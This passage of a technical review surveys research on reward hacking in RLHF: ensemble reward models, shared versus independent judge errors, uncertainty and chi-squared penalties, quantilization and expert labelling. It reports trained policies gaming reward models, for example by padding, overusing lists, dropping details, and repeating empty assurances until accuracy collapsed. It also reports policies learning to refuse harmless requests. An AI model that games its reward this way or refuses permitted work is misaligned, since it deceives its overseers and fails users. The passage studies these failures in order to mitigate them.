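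Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the lower scores, but who pays a price τ for each unit of KL divergence from the ensemble's actual distribution of scores. The lowest value the adversary can reach is

effective reward = −τ × log(average of e^(−score/τ))

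The combined score is close to the mean when τ is very high and close to the lowest score when τ is near zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately.

Suppose eight of ten ensemble members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4. The effective reward is 0.43 with τ at 1 and −0.60 with τ at 0.25. The variance version gives 0.68 and −1.48 at the same two settings, and −1.48 is lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

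When all members of the ensemble give the same score, the formula returns that score for every τ. A more pessimistic setting therefore can't help when they all give the same wrong score.

### Twenty-five reward models

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on how often ensemble members agree on a wrong answer. The researchers pretrained T5, a small language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes. (Pretraining is the initial training on large amounts of text.) Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting parameters and which sample of text they saw. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each copy as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

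Eisenstein and colleagues first had to make the scores comparable. Bradley-Terry training determines each model's scores for a prompt only up to an additive constant, so the lowest score across the ensemble would be meaningless. They added a small term to the training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

The 25 models were almost equally good on ordinary test data. The largest models for judging summaries of Reddit posts had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But more than half the time, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty.

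The researchers then compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a fine-tuning ensemble, all members start from the same pretrained copy, and in a pretraining ensemble each starts from a different one. They used best-of-N with the largest models and measured how often the selected summary beat one from the unoptimized policy:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
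| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean score | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean score | 90% |

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended to overrate the responses the others scored highest, which explains why varying only the fine-tuning seed helped less. The rule for combining scores mattered little, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

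The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, so it might share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2 as a judge, since it was not trained on those comparisons. Its ratings also favoured the ensembles over single models, but they showed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's ratings did.

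### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways the optimized responses had moved away from the training data, and found several that even a pretraining ensemble did not prevent.

One error involved lists. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were. Three of the ensemble's five reward models produced the same increase when used alone.

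On the Reddit task, the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. The longest string of characters a summary shared with the original post also doubled in length. In the human data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied only slightly more.

On a third task, where the reward measured only whether a summary was consistent with its source, the summaries became shorter and lost most of their specific numbers. Leaving out details is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes, and every reward model in the ensemble rewarded it. Ensembles helped little on this task, and pretraining their members separately made little difference.

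Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to where ensemble members tend to disagree. Members differ most on close cases, where a small change would reverse the ranking. Far from the training data, they may all extrapolate in the same direction, and optimization moves the policy into that region. In the treatment example, straight lines fitted to five different samples would all slope upward, so the ensemble would agree that t = 1 is the best treatment.

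### A more favourable result

Coste and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion two months earlier. They followed Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In half of the experiments, they randomly reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization. The ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. Taking the plain mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty. A KL penalty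 alone had to be 20 times larger to prevent it, which reduced performance considerably.

Most of the benefit came from the first four or five members. This makes the method more practical, because fine-tuning five copies of a pretrained model costs much less than pretraining a larger one.

The members all used the same pretrained model and data, including the same wrong labels. They differed only in the starting values of their final layer and the order of the training examples. These small differences still exposed many of the errors that the policy exploited. With noisy labels, the variance between members increased about 2.5 times during training when the policy optimized the mean score alone, but rose by only about 20% with the variance penalty. The unpenalized policy had evidently moved toward responses that some members overrated and others did not.

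The two experiments also define error differently. Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's score as the truth, but that model was trained on human preferences. If it overrates lists or long answers, those count as real improvements in their experiment. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human comparisons and examined the responses directly, so they could notice a habit that all the reward models rewarded. The ensembles in Coste and colleagues' study did fix a real problem, but the study's design could hide errors that the proxies and the gold model shared.

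### Separate errors and shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a precise account of which errors an ensemble removes. They write each judge's score for a response as

score = true reward + shared error + separate error

where a judge is either a reward model or a language model that grades responses. The shared error is the same for all judges, and the separate errors are independent of it and of each other. Averaging the scores of J judges gives

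variance of the mean's error = Var(shared) + Var(separate)/J

average disagreement = Var(separate) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. More judges reduce the effect of the separate errors on the mean but leave the shared error as it was. The disagreement contains no trace of the shared error, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between them.

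Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, so half of the variance is shared. The last column of the table gives the simple normal model's results for best-of-1,000 selection when the true reward also has a variance of 1.

| Judges | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement | Equivalent number of independent judges | True reward, best of 1,000 |
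|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.90 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.98 | 2.64 |

Going from 5 to 100 judges lowers the error variance only from 0.60 to 0.505. No number of judges with this correlation can do better than two independent ones. With 100 independent judges, the selected response would have a true reward of 3.23, almost as much as perfect scoring would give.

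Afrin and Shihab also prove an upper limit on the average amount by which the selected response's mean score exceeds its true reward. With K candidates and light-tailed errors, the limit is √(2v log K), excluding any error that is constant across responses to the prompt. Here v is a bound on the spread of the mean's error, which for normal errors is their variance. The extra 95 judges would lower this limit by 8%.

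The correlation in this calculation is between judges that score the same response. Afrin and Shihab separately treat errors that are constant across all responses to a prompt, because these don't affect which response is chosen. The harmful errors are the ones that all judges share and that favour some responses over others.

Greater disagreement among judges can accompany a more accurate mean. If 100 judges have independent errors, their average disagreement is 0.99 and the variance of the mean's error is only 0.01. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, disagreement drops to 0.10 and the error variance rises to 0.90. Someone who trusted the panel with less disagreement would therefore choose the much less accurate one.

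### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistical method can extract the reward models' shared error from their scores without outside information or further assumptions.

Suppose half of the candidate answers use a list, and every judge scores these answers 2 points higher on average. Lists might make the answers 2 points better, or they might make no difference and all judges overrate them by 2 points. Both explanations predict the same score from every judge for every answer, and therefore the same means, disagreements and correlations between judges, so the scores can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

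The general proof takes any function h of the response that averages zero over the candidates. In this example, h could be 1 for an answer with a list and −1 for one without. Adding h to the true reward and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves each score unchanged:

(true reward + h) + (error − h) = true reward + error

Adding judges or collecting more of their scores doesn't help, because the equation holds for each score separately. With heavy tails, we likewise couldn't tell from the distribution of scores whether the quality or the error was extreme.

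Outside information means a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judges. A stronger language model can provide one, but it makes errors too. If researchers subtract its score from the judges' scores, its errors look like an error that all the judges share. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

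### How much real judges have in common

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, this corresponds to an average error correlation of 0.33 to 0.44. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another, the best single judge did better than the panel.

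Afrin and Shihab tested selection directly by having a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems and using five judges to pick the best one. Picking the answer with the highest mean score from the five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Panels of five did 2.8 percentage points better than single judges on average, and overstated the quality of the selected answers less. But none of the more elaborate rules, including using the lowest score and penalizing disagreement, clearly improved on the mean. This is a weak test of the differences between the rules, because only about 3% of the model's answers were correct.

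Developers can also try to make the ensemble members differ. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding small language models during training for disagreeing with one another. The spread between their predictions more than doubled, but each model became less accurate, and this loss offset 93% to 106% of the added spread. These were text-prediction models, with a few million parameters in the main test, so the trade-off could be different for reward models.

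Some recent systems rely on disagreement anyway. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a reward that gives more weight to confident judges and drops cases on which they disagree. This should remove many errors that judges make separately, but it keeps any case on which all judges are confidently wrong. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ranking system that trains ensemble members on different parts of the data and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. The paper acknowledges that the penalty does not correct biases that all members share.

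A shared error can also make judges too harsh. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when language-model judges share a doubt, the model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and that a jury of several judges doesn't prevent this. Of the judges' errors, the patterned rejections of good answers were the ones that generalized. The paper compares this to the known tendency of neural networks to learn patterns before memorizing random labels one by one. Training may thus filter out some of the noise in a reward on its own but pass on the systematic errors.

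### Four evaluators that failed together

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (January 2026) reported a training run in which an ensemble did not meaningfully delay the policy's collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems without giving it the answers. After each solution, they asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward.

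When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from three other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy again collapsed while the reward rose. The policy had found similar formulas that most of the evaluators accepted.

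The experiment averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities and did not test a penalty for disagreement, which might have helped if one evaluator still gave "Yes" a low probability. But with this average, a single low probability should already have reduced the reward a great deal. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. Showing the evaluators the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

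### Where uncertainty penalties have worked

The largest reported improvement comes from an experiment without language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained agents to cross a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Some squares were traps that gave a misleading reward. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with the disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated human annotators. On the largest grid, its agents visited traps 274 times over the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard method, a reduction of 93.6%.

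Average reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Singha attributes this to the agent avoiding the traps, but it is unclear from the figures how often the agent reached the goal. The method also assumes that the expected size of the reward error has an upper limit that rises with disagreement. If the five estimates and the three annotators had all agreed on the trap's false value, the method would not have discounted it.

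Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, use diversity without a penalty. They train a reward model with several specialized parts, called experts, and then average the experts' parameters to get one ordinary model. Reinforcement learning with this model generally produced higher gold scores than with ensembles of four models with different seeds, and used a fraction of the compute, but the gold scores still declined after their peak. Fu and Xue trained the gold model on the same human preferences as the reward models, so their test, like that of Coste and colleagues, could miss errors that come from those preferences.

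The best result for a penalty on a language model's reward comes from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response, so it estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses and subtract a multiple of this overlap from that response's score.

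They trained a policy with 3 billion parameters and compared its answers with those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, using a smaller version of GPT-4o as the judge:

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensembles of five (three rules) | 47.0–50.3% | 896 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The penalty delayed the decline and raised the peak, which the ensembles barely did. In two examples from Sun and colleagues, the policy trained on the single reward model refused harmless requests, while the one trained with the penalty answered them. Their measure was also higher on mathematics, legal questions and texts in Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, whereas the ensembles' disagreement was about the same on all of them. Recognizing unfamiliar material helps against some systematic errors, because these often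 appear on inputs that the training data don't cover.

However, the measure barely penalizes a response whose score is far above all the others, because such a response overlaps with almost none of them. A rare response with 20 undeserved points would therefore be penalized less than an ordinary one, at least until the policy produced many like it.

Sun and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect the model's uncertainty by reversing a growing share of the human preferences before training. Uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preference. They regard this as correct behaviour, because the labels are then mostly consistent. It also means the penalty will subtract little from padded answers if raters consistently prefer them.

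## How far does staying close to the data protect?

An uncertainty penalty subtracts little when a reward model is confidently wrong. A different kind of pessimism depends not on the model's confidence but on how large its errors are on the reference policy's ordinary responses and how far the new policy moves away from those responses. If those errors are small, a policy that stays close to the ordinary responses can't lose much, whether the errors come from noise, misspecification or a bias that every reward model shares.

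In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) build a theory of response selection on the idea of staying close to the data. Their theory is the best reply to the claim that statistical caution handles only random noise.

### A limit on the damage from any error

Let e(y) be the error on response y, its proxy reward minus its true reward. The theory measures the reward model's quality by its mean squared error under the reference policy π₀:

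ε² = average of e(y)² over responses from π₀

It measures how far a policy π has moved by a coverage coefficient:

C(π) = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over responses from π

The coefficient is 1 if π and the reference policy π₀ are identical, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ rarely produces. A policy that samples evenly from a tenth of the reference policy's responses has a coefficient of 10. The coefficient also equals the average of (π/π₀)² over responses from π₀.

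The proxy overestimates the value of π by the average of e(y) over responses from π. To bound this, rewrite it as an average over π₀ and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

average of e under π
= average of (π/π₀) × e under π₀
≤ √(average of (π/π₀)² under π₀) × √(average of e² under π₀)
= ε × √C(π)

The bound holds for any errors whose mean square is ε², even if an adversary chooses them. The errors don't have to be random, independent of quality or zero on average. If ε is 0.05, a policy with a coefficient of 10 can't be overestimated by more than 0.16.

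Best-of-N raises any response's probability by at most a factor of N, the number of draws, so its coefficient is at most N. Calculating the coefficient from the density of the winner's percentile gives N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The largest possible overestimate therefore grows roughly with the square root of N.

### Sampling from the top tenth

In the treatment example, the data are noiseless and a straight line misses a sudden drop after t = 0.99. Ordinary pessimism failed there because the posterior was far too narrow. But the root mean squared error stays at 0.058 no matter how much data the analyst collects.

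Suppose the analyst samples evenly from the levels with the highest predictions instead of choosing t = 1:

| Levels sampled | C | Predicted outcome | True outcome | Overestimate | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 10 | 0.945 | 0.909 | 0.036 | 0.182 |
| Top hundredth | 100 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.577 |
| Top thousandth | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.050 | 0.945 | 1.823 |
| Only t = 1 | infinite | 0.995 | 0 | 0.995 | none |

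The bound is loose for the top tenth but fairly tight for the top hundredth, where almost all the error lies. It isn't useful for smaller fractions, because outcomes can't exceed 1.

The top tenth is the best fraction in this example. For a fraction q of at least 0.01, the true outcome is (2 − q − 0.01/q)/1.98, which peaks at 0.909 when q = 0.1. This is slightly better than the 0.875 from best-of-14, the best setting for best-of-N.

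An analyst who knows only that ε is 0.058 can still choose well. Subtracting the bound from the prediction gives a guaranteed outcome of

0.995 × (1 − q/2) − 0.058/√q

which is highest at a q of about 0.15. The analyst is then certain of at least 0.77 and gets 0.90, without suspecting that there is a drop or knowing where it might be.

Quantilization, which means sampling at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, also has a simpler guarantee. It raises no option's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so it can't raise the average overestimate by more than that either. In the treatment example, the average overestimate under the old data is 0.0049, counting only the levels that the line overrates. It can therefore be at most 0.049 when sampling from the top tenth and 0.49 when sampling from the top hundredth.

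Quantilization also helps in the earlier model where one response in 10,000 receives 20 undeserved points. Sampling from the top hundredth of responses gives an average true reward of 1.9, and sampling from the top thousandth gives 2.2, compared with 1.1 for picking the best of 100,000. But the top ten-thousandth consists almost entirely of faulty responses and gives zero, so choosing the fraction requires some idea of how rare the worst errors are.

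### What no algorithm can avoid

Huang and colleagues define an algorithm's loss as the amount by which its true reward falls short of that of some better policy, here called the target. They prove that for every algorithm and every coverage level C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a case in which the target's coefficient is at most C and

loss ≥ ¼ × ε × √C

The proof uses a proxy that gives every response the same score, so the algorithm can't learn anything from it, however much computation it uses. Huang and colleagues then choose the true reward that is as unfavourable to the algorithm's policy as the error limit allows. If that policy has moved far from the reference policy, it does worse than the reference policy, and if it has stayed close, it does worse than a policy that moved further.

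For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the loss is at most of the order of

C × log(1/ε)/N + ε × √N

The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the target's. The second term comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz bound and grows without limit as N increases. Ignoring logarithms, the best choice of N gives a loss of order (C × ε²)^(1/3).

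Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N loses about ε√N, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof. They also show that, for any N developers choose, there is a case with good coverage in which the loss is about ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.001, that is about 0.01, roughly ten times the loss that the lower bound requires. This happens because raising N finds better responses but also lets the output move further from the reference policy.

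Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if the target never multiplies any response's probability by more than a moderate factor. This condition is stricter than requiring a small average ratio, because the average can be small even when a few ratios are enormous.

### A penalty that follows from the bound

The Cauchy-Schwarz bound suggests a better method. A policy's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus ε√C, so developers can look for the policy with the highest guaranteed value. For any positive number β, ε√C is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β). This gives

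true reward ≥ average proxy reward − βC/2 − ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy. Maximizing the rest amounts to maximizing the proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues define as (C − 1)/2. The solution multiplies each response's original probability by

max(0, (proxy reward − s)/β)

where the threshold s makes the new probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below s disappear, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.

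Applying the bound once to this policy and once to the target shows that the loss is at most ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β), where C is now the target's coefficient. Setting β to ε/√C makes this 2ε√C. That is eight times the lower bound, so no algorithm could improve on it by more than a factor of eight in the worst case.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm approximates this policy without training. It draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate s. It then goes through a set of responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. Drawing more responses makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't make the algorithm favor high scores more strongly, because β alone controls that. The guarantee therefore doesn't weaken as N grows. The true reward can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

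### The test on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on several sets of questions, including the GSM8K test set of roughly 1,000 school mathematics problems. They drew about 20,000 answers per problem from each of several small language models and resampled from these to simulate different values of N. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

With the 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the chi-squared method's accuracy rose and then levelled off. The table compares the methods with up to 8,192 draws, using this reward model and a stronger one, ArmoRM. The figures are percentage changes relative to the reference policy's accuracy.

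| Reference policy | OpenAssistant, best-of-N | OpenAssistant, chi-squared | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N made every policy worse than no selection. The chi-squared method prevented that but gained little, and with ArmoRM, best-of-N did better than the chi-squared method for all four policies. On a problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ArmoRM's highest-scoring answer was correct, so a larger search could only help and staying close to the data was a hindrance.

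The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues reported its results at the best β but fixed N for best-of-N. They found that best-of-N performed similarly with a well-chosen N. They attribute this to the true reward being all-or-nothing, which means the ideal policy samples evenly from the correct answers and so meets the stricter coverage condition. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

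### KL and chi-squared penalties

RLHF usually penalizes the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while C averages the ratio itself. A policy that occasionally gives extremely rare responses can therefore have a low KL divergence and a very large C. In an earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, a policy had a KL divergence of 0.15 and a C of about 100,000.

Suppose half of all ordinary responses are worth 0 and half are worth 0.2, and the proxy scores them correctly. One response in a million is worth 0 but scores 1. Developers set each penalty so that the optimized policy favours the better half of the ordinary responses to the same degree:

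| Share of the better half among ordinary responses | Faulty responses under a KL penalty | Faulty responses under a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.0008% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.001% |

Under the KL penalty, a response's weight grows exponentially with its score. The faulty responses score five times as high as good ones, so if good responses gain a factor of 99 over poor ones, faulty responses gain a factor of 99⁵, or nearly ten billion. Under the chi-squared penalty, the weight grows linearly, and the faulty responses become only about ten times as common.

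Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) had already proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this kind of overfitting. Their remedy changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The change adds a chi-squared divergence penalty to the KL penalty, and the resulting guarantee requires the data to cover only the target policy, not every policy that training might consider.

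The shape of the penalty doesn't always matter much. In the treatment example, the best chi-squared penalty gives a true outcome of 0.89 and the best KL penalty gives 0.87. The error in this example covers a hundredth of the range and is no larger than the ordinary differences in score, so the KL penalty's exponential weighting puts less extra weight on the cases with the error.

### Where the guarantee runs out

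The guaranteed loss shrinks only as fast as ε does. More comparisons reduce the part of ε that comes from noise, but in the treatment example ε stays at 0.058 even with unlimited data. The lower bound implies that a better algorithm can't remove the remaining loss without further information about the errors.

Staying close also prevents a policy from making rare good responses common, which is part of what makes reinforcement learning useful. A policy that always gives an answer the reference policy produces once in a million times has a coefficient C of 1,000,000, so the estimate of its value could be off by 1,000ε. C is always at least e^KL, the same quantity that made reweighting old data impractical, so the bound soon becomes useless as training moves a policy away from the reference.

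Much of that distance may be harmless, because changes in wording move a policy away from the reference without affecting quality. The bound has to count all movement as dangerous because it contains no information about which responses have the large errors.

The right penalty depends on ε and on the target's coverage, and developers usually know neither. They could estimate ε by checking a random sample of responses, but such a sample can miss rare errors. In the treatment example, an analyst might check 100 random records and happen to draw none from the last hundredth. The analyst would then typically estimate ε at 0.009 instead of 0.058 and sample from the top 4%. The true outcome would be 0.87, which is below the supposedly guaranteed 0.93 but still far better than the outcome of maximizing the prediction.

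Both quantities also refer to a single prompt. A reward model with a small average error across many prompts can have a large error on a particular prompt, and the developers won't know which prompt.

Finally, the true reward in the theorem has to be the quality that developers care about. Suppose they measure ε against raters' judgements, and the raters overrate padded answers. The theorem then limits only the loss in the raters' approval. The difference between approval and quality is a further error that the developers haven't measured, and the same factor √C can magnify it.

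### Assuming a correlation instead

Developers might find it easier to say how well a proxy tracks the true reward than how large its errors are. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward are assumed to have a correlation of r on the reference policy's behavior, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns.

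Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward function with the assumed correlation and choose the policy that does best under the worst of them. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Then the improvement in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

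r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(C − 1 − P²)

The formula splits the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The first term is the gain from the part that follows the proxy, and the second is the most the remainder could take away, again by Cauchy-Schwarz.

In the treatment example, the correlation is 0.98. The formula guarantees a true outcome of 0.79 for the top tenth, slightly better than the 0.76 that follows from ε. For the top hundredth, it guarantees only 0.42, less than the 0.5 from picking a level at random, so a correlation of 0.98 doesn't justify a search that selective.

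Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and tomato watering, and on RLHF with a small language model's reward as the proxy and a larger one's as the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected, because Liu and colleagues' method maximizes worst-case reward. Their true rewards were competitive. In the RLHF test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly.

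The correlation is as hard to know as ε. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation yet.

The method also relies on a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy does something than the reference policy did. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly, even the older method's policies spent much less time in situations the reference policy had never reached. A poorly trained network had evidently set the penalty too low in those situations, where it mattered most. The assumed correlation does not limit rewards there, and Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered such situations from their averages.

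### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

The chi-squared penalty treats two equally rare responses with the same score alike, even if one is a new phrasing of a good answer and the other is nonsense. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that KL penalties restrict the wording of responses too much. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking were clear outliers in the reward model's internal representation. They therefore penalize a response according to its distance, in that representation, from the reference policy's typical responses.

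Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to detect unfamiliar responses. It learns to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary responses from the language model. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the score. The training needs no human labels, and the penalty for a response takes roughly as much compute as its score. They describe the earlier chi-squared algorithm, which Block helped develop, as too conservative in practice.

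They trained the network only on GSM8K problems and tested it with the OpenAssistant reward model on GSM8K and two harder question sets. They drew up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
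| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. This improved on the chi-squared method, which rarely beat a well-tuned best-of-N. But ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked almost as well, and it worked better on the harder questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual answers, and the reward model contributed little or did harm.

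Yu and colleagues conclude that the penalty favours answers that follow the format instructions, which usually goes with correctness on these problems but might not on other tasks. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first.

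Larger versions of the network predicted the features with about half the error, but the selected answers were slightly less accurate, because these networks also predicted the features of unusual responses well, which made those responses harder to detect. Predicting the features of a random network, a common technique in other areas of reinforcement learning, worked much worse and never raised accuracy above 74.9% at 512 draws.

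A novelty penalty can catch an error that all the reward models share, which a penalty for disagreement between them can't, but only if the response looks unusual. If the reference policy already pads many of its answers, for example, neither a novelty penalty nor a coverage penalty will do much to discourage padding.

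## Can new labels and tests repair the reward where the policy goes?

Staying close to the reference policy limits the damage from reward errors but does not correct them. To correct them, developers need information about the responses that optimization favours. The most direct way to get it is to label some of those responses.

In the earlier model, where one response in 10,000 receives 20 undeserved points, developers need about 30,000 random labels for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. Searching for high scores exploits this error, but it also puts faulty responses at the top of the list, where a few labels are enough to find them. If developers draw 100,000 responses and label only the 20 with the highest scores, about ten of the 20 will be faulty, and the labels will identify them. The best of the others has an average true reward of about 3.9, compared with 1.1 for the response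 with the highest score.

Finding an error doesn't always repair the reward, however. In the treatment example, a single label at t = 1 shows an outcome of 0 where the line predicts 0.995. If the analyst collects labels there until they make up half the data and then refits the line, the slope drops from 0.995 to 0.25, but the line is still highest at t = 1. More labels at that point would never make the slope negative, so the analyst also has to change the model, for instance by fitting a curve.

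### Which responses should experts label?

When labels have to come from doctors or lawyers, developers can afford only a few. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a way to choose them called envelope sampling. The developers start with a judge that may be wrong and proceed in four steps:

1. They train a policy against the uncorrected judge.
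2. They draw responses from this policy and keep a selection that favours the ones it rarely produces.
3. Experts label the selected responses, and the developers use the labels to correct the judge.
4. The developers return to the reference policy and train it against the corrected judge.

The selection has to allow for uncertainty about where the final training will lead, because the corrected judge is not yet known. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the corrected judge and the true reward both lie within a certain distance of the original judge. Each reward within that distance would produce a somewhat different policy. For every response, they take the highest probability that any of these policies could give it. These probabilities form the envelope, and the method selects responses in proportion to them.

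In the simplest version, no reward differs from the judge by more than M on any response. If the policy trained on the judge gives a response probability p, the highest possible probability is

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−2M/τ))

where τ is again the price of moving away from the reference policy. Suppose that e^(2M/τ) is 100 and that there are only four possible responses:

| Probability under the policy trained on the judge | Highest probability under any possible policy | Share of the labels |
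|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 40% |
| 9% | 91% | 37% |
| 0.9% | 48% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 4% |

Labels drawn directly from the trained policy would nearly all go to its favourite response.

The guarantee concerns regret, which here is how far the final policy falls short of a policy trained on the true reward. Both policies count their average true reward minus the KL penalty. The bound is

regret ≤ R × V / (2τ)

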